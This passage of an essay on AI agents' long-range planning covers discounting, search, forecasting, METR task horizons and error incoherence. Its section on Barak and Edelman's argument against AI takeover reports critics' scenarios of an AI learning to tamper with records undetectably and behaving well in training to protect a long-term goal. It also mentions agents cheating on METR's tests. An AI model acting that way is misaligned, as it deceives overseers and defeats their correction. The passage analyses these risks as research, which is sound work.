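A small change in γ can reverse a decision. Suppose a new sign costs $100 today and will bring in $200 in 100 days. At γ = 0.99 the $200 is worth $73 now, so the agent refuses. At 0.9973 it is worth about $153, so the agent buys the sign. Discounting need not be mere impatience, because an agent with a 1 per cent chance of being shut down each day has a reason to use γ = 0.99 even if it cares about every day equally. (With a constant γ, the passage of time doesn't change which of two future rewards the agent prefers, but with some other ways of discounting it does.)

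Raising γ changes how far ahead the agent cares, but it gives the agent no better idea of what next year will bring.

### The cost of searching, and what sub-goals save

Even with a perfect model, an agent can't compare every plan. If it has 10 options at each of 12 steps, there are 10¹² possible sequences. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would take about 12 days to check them all, or nearly four months if the plan were one step longer.

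The usual solution is to split the task. Suppose the agent divides the 12 steps into four sub-goals of three steps each: get the premises ready, fill the shelves, attract customers, and pay off the loan. Each sub-goal has 1,000 possible sequences, so four separate searches cover only 4,000 sequences. The same computer would finish in four thousandths of a second.

Splitting a plan into sub-goals removes any guarantee that the pieces fit together. Suppose the agent has $2,100 in the bank and its current sub-goal is to fill the shelves as cheaply as possible. One supplier charges $2,000, payable now, and another charges $2,200, payable in June. The first supplier is cheaper, but paying it leaves $100, and the agent needs $300 for its next sub-goal, advertising in April. A search over the whole plan would have shown that the more expensive supplier was the right choice. The agent could instead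 make the sub-goal "fill the shelves and keep $300 in the bank", but only if it already knows that it will need the cash later.

The figure of 4,000 also assumes that somebody has supplied the sub-goals. If the agent has to choose each of the three intermediate sub-goals from 10 possibilities, it must search from the beginning and from 10 points at each of the three later stages, which makes 31 starting points. At 1,000 sequences each, the total is 31,000, still far fewer than 10¹². The reduction is real as long as the 10 possibilities include good ones and describe everything that matters for the next stage.

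Agents have other shortcuts. A chess program stops searching after some number of moves and estimates how good the position is. An agent built on a language model usually considers only a few plausible actions. Considering three options per step instead of 10 cuts the number of possible 12-step sequences from a trillion to 531,441. But the agent may miss the best action if it looks implausible, like sacrificing a queen in chess.

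### Hidden information

So far the agent has known what situation it was in. Often it doesn't. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival shop will open nearby. The agent then learns that builders are at work in an empty unit, which is 80 per cent likely if a rival is coming and 20 per cent likely otherwise. Its probability of a rival should rise to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

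and its plans should change accordingly. It may also be worth spending an hour asking the landlord. With full information a call like that would be a waste of time, so hidden information gives the agent a whole new kind of action to consider.

It also makes the search much larger. Suppose the shop can be in any of 100 situations and the agent can always see which one. The best action then depends only on the current situation and the number of steps left. The agent can work backwards from the last step, assessing 10 actions in each of 100 situations at each of 12 steps, which is 12,000 assessments.

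Now suppose the situation is hidden from the agent, and each step brings one of two signals, good sales or bad sales. Different histories of signals generally leave the agent with different beliefs, so a complete plan needs a separate action for each history. That means one action for the first step, two for the second, four for the third, and so on up to 2,048 for the twelfth, or 4,095 in total. With 10 options for each action, there are 10⁴⁰⁹⁵ possible plans.

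Good methods avoid checking most of these plans, but no known method removes the difficulty in general. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the agent can't fully observe its situation. Nobody knows an efficient general method for PSPACE-complete problems, and most experts believe none exists. Efficient methods do exist when the agent sees everything. The 1987 proof concerns exact solutions to the worst cases, so an agent may still find a good enough plan for a particular shop. Planning becomes harder still when several agents each see a different part of the situation.

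### Whether an agent needs a model at all

The planning loop starts from a model, but a capable agent may not need one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. Many later systems have learned to act well without being given an explicit model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this independence is only partial. Their theorem applies to an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a series of sub-goals. If the agent is reasonably good at all of them, anyone who can observe its choices can work out the probabilities that govern its world. The agent's policy must therefore contain that information, whether or not anyone put it there.

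The proof works by offering the agent a choice between goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often handing out leaflets raises the shop's sales. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can hand out leaflets 100 times and see sales rise on at most 30 of those occasions, or on more than 30. The agent's first action must show which it is aiming for, and a competent agent will aim for the more likely one. The observer then repeats the test with 40, 50, 60 and so on in place of 30. If the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at around 60, leaflets must work about 60 per cent of the time.

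The error in the observer's estimate P̂ of a true probability P is at most

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

where n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate, defined so that it succeeds at least 1−δ times as often as the best possible agent. Take P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. With n = 11 the error is at most 0.24, and with n = 101 it is at most 0.07. Even an agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but did so on goals with 1,001 sub-goals, would have to encode the probability to within 0.07. In this setting, long-range competence requires accurate knowledge.

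The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than P. The agent could therefore do well on nearly all its goals while treating a one-in-a-hundred disaster as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also proved that, by contrast, an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. In an experiment with a random world of 20 states and five actions, they trained agents on progressively more data and recovered the agents' models. The average error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

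The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, since a policy could contain it in the form of very good habits. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and that the rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumption of full observation and extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. But the proof still assumes fixed rules, which a shop's customers and competitors don't follow.

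Richens and colleagues conclude that if an agent needs an accurate model to be reliably good at varied long-range goals, it can be that good only where learning such a model is feasible.

### Errors that double

In some systems, small errors in measurement grow until the forecast is worthless. Mathematicians call such systems chaotic, and the weather is the standard example. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error is about 1,000 times its starting size. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 20 days. The general rule is

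extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement in measurement)

A thousandfold improvement therefore extends the forecast by about 20 days, and a millionfold improvement extends it by about 40. The cost of better instruments and bigger computers may grow enormously while each improvement adds only a few weeks.

This limits predictions of detail more than predictions of averages. Nobody can say in January whether it will rain on 14 July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, and that is enough to plan for selling cold drinks. An agent can also measure again, for example by checking the forecast every morning, so that it never has to rely on a prediction 40 days old. Detailed long-range forecasts matter most for commitments the agent can't easily undo, such as a five-year lease.

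### Barak and Edelman on long-range strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use this kind of limit to argue against a common picture of advanced AI systems using their superior intelligence to outmanoeuvre humanity through long, intricate plans. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields, and they assume for the sake of argument that somebody will build AI that can plan years ahead, but they doubt that such a system would have much of an advantage.

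Barak and Edelman compare an AI that has long-term goals with people who have AI tools with short-term goals. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits. Designing a bridge is short-term even though the bridge has to last, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is long-term, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has followed it. They argue that an AI could take control only if systems with long-term goals were much more powerful than people assisted by AI tools with short-term goals.

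They think this is unlikely because prediction has diminishing returns. A sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple rule by a wide margin at short range, but the margin shrinks for forecasts further ahead, and beyond the prediction horizon more intelligence doesn't help. They claim only that small initial differences in economies and companies matter a great deal later, not that these systems are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. Their main evidence for this pattern is weather forecasting, where accuracy has improved greatly with technology but still falls sharply at longer range.

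Barak and Edelman imagine two ways for a company to use AI. In the first, a human chief executive has an AI adviser, which can simulate the effects of decisions and must explain its recommendations in terms of something measurable. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the second, an AI is the chief executive. It pursues a strategy that nobody else can evaluate, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through an enormous number of possible moves and replies. The company would have to follow the strategy blindly for years to get any benefit. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in a world as unpredictable as ours, and they doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

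Swedish men used to take a cognitive ability test for the army, and researchers later matched their scores to their occupations.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
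| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies, who earned three times as much. If leading a company or a country depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. An average score of 0.85 is only at about the 80th percentile.

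It may also be hard to train an AI for long tasks. Suppose it learns by trial and error and gets a reward only at the end. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 194 gets through 50 steps, so the AI rarely gets any useful feedback. In a task like running a company, it also can't return to an earlier point and try something else, as a chess program can.

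### Replies to the argument

The Swedish data drew the sharpest criticism on online forums. An alignment researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI replied that the data support almost no conclusions, because companies don't choose their leaders perfectly, experience matters a lot, and the test measures only one of many loosely related abilities. The researcher added that high pay for chief executives might even suggest that ability in the job matters a great deal. Another reader pointed to *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which used the same Swedish records and found that chief executives' cognitive ability rose steadily with company size and pay, though the effect wasn't very large. In the table above, it rises from 0.4 in the smallest companies to 0.85 in the largest. Edelman agreed that the Swedish data might be the weakest part of the essay.

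Extrapolating from people to machines is also a problem. If all humans have fairly similar planning ability, luck and circumstances could easily hide the differences between them, and a system far outside the human range could still have an advantage. Barak granted that he couldn't rule this out, but said there was no evidence for it, whereas there was plenty of evidence that processing more information helps with medium-term tasks.

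Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objected to the argument from chaos. The claim that all information about the starting point eventually disappears holds for systems that stay within fixed bounds, as the weather does. But wealth and technology have kept growing for a very long time, and an agent that gained an early lead in them might keep it. She also pointed out that processes in the world run at different speeds, so a planner can start with the slow ones, which it can predict, and work back to what it should do this week. Barak answered that a simple rule can usually capture the predictable part of the future, so a more intelligent planner would gain little from it.

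The exchange leaves open how much of the slow, predictable part is really simple, and neither side offered measurements. A shop agent doesn't need great intelligence to know that December will be busy. But working out which of two neighbourhoods will grow over the next ten years may take a lot of research, which would give a planner an advantage that no amount of short-term skill could replace.

Some critics thought an AI could be dangerous without meeting all of the essay's requirements. The researcher who had worked at OpenAI argued that most long-range planning is short-range thinking about long-range questions. Someone can form, check and revise a ten-year plan in an afternoon. He also noted that language models learn a lot about how the world changes over long periods, although their basic training only involves predicting the next word. If he is right, the difficulty of training an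 AI on ten-year tasks is a smaller obstacle than it appears.

He disagreed with Barak and Edelman mainly about where long-term goals would come from. They assumed that developers would create them to get better long-term plans. But suppose a company rewards an AI for code that looks good in its first hour of use, and the AI learns to tamper with the records. Months later, the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the AI to stop. The AI might learn to be honest, or it might learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever discover, which would give it a reason to care about the distant future. An AI that already had a long-term goal might also behave well in training to keep that goal from being changed. He put the chance that this second problem would become serious and hard to fix at perhaps 25 per cent.

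Neither route requires the AI to forecast better than people. Barak answered that an AI with bad intentions and no special foresight would be one more deceptive actor in a world that already has many, and would not dominate everyone else. That seems right for a single system, but it is less reassuring if such systems do most of the world's work.

Barak predicted that AI working on its own for long periods would consist of parts that each make progress people can understand. For example, a self-driving car would cross the United States by completing many short drives. Its makers wouldn't train it by repeatedly sending it out from New York and rewarding it only when it reached Los Angeles. He therefore expected long plans to consist of sub-goals that people could check, with the benefits and drawbacks that sub-goals bring.

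### What AI forecasters can now do

The argument about diminishing returns is partly a claim about forecasting, which people can score. In February, Metaculus (2026), a large forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI systems could pass them by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, out of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI systems matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a regularly updated set of questions.

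AI forecasting systems mostly run on the same language models that the public uses, with added software that guides their research. Their great advantage is how much they can read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen writes that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He also warns that recent tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict tests of AI against people, and that the systems are sometimes too confident.

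Commercial success is weaker evidence. A developer of Preseen's system turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but we can learn little about average returns from a few big winners among many gamblers. FutureSearch, another company in the field, gave its AI $100,000 to manage on Kalshi, and the portfolio grew by 6 per cent between June and September. Hindustan Times reports both results.

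The forecasting results count against the idea that politics and business are too messy for superior information processing to help. They are consistent with the view of Barak and Edelman, who expected AI to do well over medium time spans. The Cup's questions were settled by September, so they tested forecasts over a season or less, whereas Barak and Edelman's essay was about strategies lasting years. A better test would be whether AI's lead over people shrinks as questions take longer to settle, from one year to five to ten.

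There is some evidence that more skilled forecasters can predict considerably further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The extra 240 days would have been enough to change most of the shop agent's decisions for the year. But 300 days is still less than a year, and the study compared only human forecasters.

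AI systems can also make forecasts over decades, but nobody can score them yet. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system put the chance at 7 per cent. It reasoned that several things would all have to go right, including the science, the clinical trials and the public's willingness to use the products. This approach is sensible, since even four independent conditions with an even chance each would bring the probability down to about 6 per cent. But it is also fairly simple, and a careful person could apply it, so the example doesn't show that the system can predict further ahead than people can.

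The record on shorter questions does weaken the essay's point about trust. A board doesn't have to understand how an AI makes its forecasts if it can check how often they have come true. It can't check a ten-year strategy this way, because the strategy produces only one result, after ten years. But a company could still reasonably give more authority to a system that has made hundreds of good forecasts.

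Winning a forecasting tournament is different from planning, because most tournament questions are about what will happen, while a planner needs to know what would happen if it did one thing rather than another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a later post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions.

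Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Shops that hold clearance sales in March are probably more likely than others to close by June, because many of them are already in trouble. An accurate forecaster would therefore predict a higher chance of closure if a shop held a sale. But an agent deciding whether to hold one needs to know whether the sale itself would make closure more likely. The sale might instead help the shop stay open by bringing in enough money to pay June's rent.

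## Keeping to a plan until it is finished

An agent that has chosen a good plan may still not finish it. Its preferences may change along the way, or it may make a mistake that ruins the plan. A designer can prevent some of these changes by choosing the right formula for valuing the future, but mistakes are harder to prevent.

### When the agent changes its mind

Suppose the shop agent has some old shelving to sell. One dealer will pay $100 for it in 10 days, and another will pay $150 in 12 days. The agent values a payment of A dollars that is D days away at

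value = A / (1 + D)

This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops steeply over the first few days of waiting and more slowly after that.

| Day | Value of $100 on day 10 | Value of $150 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the second dealer. By day 7 it is indifferent, and on day 10 it takes the $100, although it has learned nothing new about either dealer. It would also have paid a small fee on day 0 to swap the first deal for the second, and another fee on day 10 to swap back.

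The preference reverses because the two extra days matter more as they come closer. On day 0 they raise 1 + D from 11 to 13, which lowers the value of a payment by 15 per cent. On day 10 they raise it from 1 to 3, which lowers the value by two thirds. With a constant daily discount factor γ, two extra days always multiply the value by γ², so the later payment is always worth 1.5γ² times the earlier one. If γ is 0.9, the ratio is about 1.2, and the agent waits for the $150 as planned. If γ is 0.8, the agent is less patient and the ratio is 0.96, so it plans from the beginning to take the $100 and then takes it.

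An agent that discounts hyperbolically can still protect its plan if it foresees that its preferences will change, for instance by signing a contract with the second dealer on day 0. A constant γ doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish what it starts. An agent built on a language model usually has no explicit discount formula, and it can abandon a plan by losing track of it.

### How small risks of failure add up

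Suppose a plan has 100 steps, every step has to succeed, and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, its chance rises to 90 per cent.

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step plan. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step plan. Making a tenth as many mistakes lets the agent handle plans about ten times as long, though the difference would be hard to notice in a test of single steps.

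This arithmetic assumes that one mistake is fatal and that the steps fail independently. Many mistakes in running a shop do less damage. A late milk order, for example, loses a day's sales and little else. The assumption that one mistake is fatal fits better when each step uses the result of the one before, as in a long calculation or a large piece of software.

### Ord's constant failure rate

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's task horizons. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a skilled person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

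P = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon. The formula is the one for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes 50 per cent of two-hour tasks, 25 per cent of four-hour tasks and 71 per cent of one-hour tasks. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two days' work. If it has an even chance of getting through Monday's part, it has only a one-in-four chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

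It follows that the 80 per cent horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, or about a third. The 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99.9 per cent horizon is about a seven-hundredth. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

Ord liked the model partly for its simplicity. It gives the same answer whether one treats an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. He found it matched METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, though he compared the curves by eye and called for a proper statistical test. METR's figures for three AI models allow a simple check.

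| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older suite of tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 | at least 5 h 9 min |

The model fits well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data Ord used, but poorly for the two later agents. It predicts that Opus 4.5 would manage 90-minute tasks at 80 per cent reliability, but Opus 4.5 managed only 27-minute tasks. Applied to Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon, the model gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 9.6 hours, well short of 16. Both agents did worse on short tasks than their performance on long ones would suggest.

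The Opus figure is not conclusive on its own, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for its 50 per cent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At the bottom of that range, a constant failure rate would predict an 80 per cent horizon of 35 minutes, which is not far from the estimated 27 minutes.

### Where METR's figures come from

When several people complete a task, METR defines its length as the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two. The people start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

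It then runs the agent six times on each task, or about a thousand times in all, and looks for runs in which the agent got credit by cheating. The curve it fits to the results is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is again the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one. For Opus 4.5 the ratio in the table implies a β of about 0.6, a much gentler slope.

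To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent can do and enough that are too long for it. Its suite has few very long tasks, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added this warning in May 2026 along with the result for Mythos Preview. That result, "at least 16 hours", means that the agent was nearly too capable for the suite to measure, and it gives little indication of how much longer a task the agent could have handled.

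Shorter horizons are uncertain too. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of tasks in January, its estimates rose by 11 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 55 per cent for GPT-5, but fell by 35 and 57 per cent for two versions of GPT-4. Errors in the human times also matter. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The rate of progress was much steadier, as the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

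Doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. They found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

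METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

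That weakness matters for long plans, because a program can't usually mark a year of running a shop as right or wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, argues that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. It cites OpenAI's records of how its own staff use AI, where the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Companies' records have problems too, since staff choose which tasks to give an AI. But METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks, so a horizon measured on software tasks is probably too optimistic for running a shop.

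### Whether failures become rarer during a task

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had persuaded him that an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the further it has already got. The reanalysis used a slightly more general formula,

P = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's original model. The failure rate falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. The example below shows the difference for an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 100 minutes.

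| Task length | Success with a constant rate (k = 1) | Success with a falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 93% | 84% |
| 100 min | 50% | 50% |
| 200 min | 25% | 35% |
| 400 min | 6% | 20% |

With k = 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is about 0.15 of the 50 per cent horizon. This is still higher than the ratio for Opus 4.5, but much closer to it than 0.32 is. A ratio of 0.15 would put Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon at about 20 hours.

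The formula is not much help in estimating horizons at very high reliability. METR's curve fits the same data slightly better but gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long as the formula does. Ord concluded that nobody knows these horizons with any confidence, although much useful work requires 99 per cent reliability.

A falling failure rate would be encouraging for long plans, because an agent would become less likely to fail as its work went on. But a curve like METR's can also flatten because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, and its failure rate stays constant within each task. It completes 72 per cent of one-hour tasks, 56 per cent of two-hour tasks and 41 per cent of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant rate, 72 per cent at one hour would imply only 26 per cent at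 four. The curve is flatter here because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly from the easier half.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of this kind can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task, and proposed running each task twice to find out. In the example, the agent's chance of succeeding at a one-hour task both times is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.87 = 56 per cent, the same as its chance of completing a two-hour task once. The two chances are always equal if the rate is constant within a task, because doing a task twice then carries the same risk as doing one twice as long. If the rate fell within a task, the second hour of a two-hour task would be safer than the first, so a single task would have to be longer than two hours to carry the same risk as two one-hour runs. If the rate rose, that single task would be shorter than two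 hours.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. For the leading models, the matching task was typically only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising rate. The result was clearest for five models in METR's older data. In the newer data, it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

The analysis relies on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify, including that difficulty varies among long tasks in the same way as among short ones. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. Even if the result is right, it doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more error-prone as they work. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI. Settling this would require testing agents on shorter and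 longer versions of the same task.

METR's repeated runs show that an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had had a 50 per cent chance of success, six runs would all have ended the same way on only about 3 per cent of tasks. Much of the failure that looks like accumulated bad luck therefore happens because the agent lacks some ability that the task requires.

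### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The 37 per cent chance of finishing a 100-step plan applies to an agent that never corrects its mistakes. Suppose the agent still makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, but notices and repairs nine out of ten before they do any harm. Only one step in a thousand now goes wrong permanently, and the chance of finishing rises to 90 per cent, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many mistakes and corrected none.

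It can also check its work at intervals. Suppose it divides the 100 steps into ten stages of ten, checks the result of each stage, and repeats a failed stage once. A stage succeeds at the first attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, and within two attempts with probability 1 − 0.096² = 0.991. The chance that all ten stages succeed is about 91 per cent, and repeating failed stages adds roughly 10 per cent to the work.

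The checks have to be reliable, because the chance of finishing drops to 58 per cent if they catch only half of the failed stages. The agent must also be able to undo a failed stage, which is possible if the mistake is in a spreadsheet but not if it has sent an angry letter to its only milk supplier. A second attempt is useful only if it might turn out differently. On the third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed, trying again would have achieved nothing without new information or a new method.

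In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced METR's horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. People do comparatively well on long tasks. In METR's early data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, though he noted that combining people of different abilities would also flatten the curve of success rate against task length, just as combining tasks of different difficulty would.

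Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. If the shop agent records a delivery that never arrived, its next order will be too small, and it may then misread the drop in sales as a lack of demand. Agents left to run simulated businesses have broken down in similar ways. An agent that treats its own notes as fact needs an independent way to check them, such as counting the stock.

### The "hot mess" theory

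The mistakes considered so far stop an agent from reaching its goal. Some safety researchers worry more about an agent that succeeds at the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues, whose measure of error incoherence separates steady mistakes from erratic ones, asked which problem would dominate as AI systems become more capable.

Their co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had raised the question in 2023. Arguments about misaligned superintelligence usually assume that a more intelligent system will pursue its goal more single-mindedly. Sohl-Dickstein thought people were a counterexample, because they are the most intelligent animals but also "a hot mess" of conflicting aims. He tested the idea with the survey described earlier, in which five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. All eleven had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Entities ranked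 as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The pattern held within each category. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot. He also acknowledged that the pattern might reflect the limits of the people judging. A crow may pursue its aims as consistently as a sea anemone does but seem less coherent because we understand fewer of its actions.

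An AI could become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggested calculating an entity's effective capability by multiplying its total capability by the share of it that works towards a common end. If total capability rises from 10 to 30 while that share falls from 80 to 50 per cent, effective capability still rises from 8 to 15.

The 2026 paper replaced these impressions with measurements. In the earlier example, where the right price for an item is $5, two versions of the agent might each choose between two prices with equal probability.

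| Version | Prices | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $6 or $10 | $8 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| New | $4 or $8 | $6 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |

The new version is much better, but a larger share of its remaining error varies from run to run. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues applied the same idea to the probabilities a model gave the possible answers, comparing each run with the average run and the average run with the correct answer. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed in each run.

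The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. They answered questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They also did programming tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes reported faults in real software, and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every run.

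### Longer reasoning and larger models

On all these tests, errors were more incoherent in runs with longer reasoning or more actions. But harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split each question's runs at the median reasoning length and compared the two halves. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. The same was true of programming runs with more actions.

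Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the extra budget may help a model go back and correct itself. This reduction was much smaller than the increase in incoherence when a model happened to reason for longer.

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy MMLU questions but slightly less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on both sets of questions.

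In a separate experiment that looked at goal-seeking more directly, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. At every size, the networks' errors became more incoherent as they took more steps. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

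An agent can reduce the variance of its answers by averaging several of them. With o4-mini on GPQA, combining the answers from E runs divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If the new version of the shop agent averaged four prices, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50. But some actions, such as signing a lease, can't be averaged.

In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about AI that consistently pursues a badly chosen goal because its training rewarded that. The experiments could not measure this risk because the tasks had clear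 right answers.

### Objections to the measure and the conclusions

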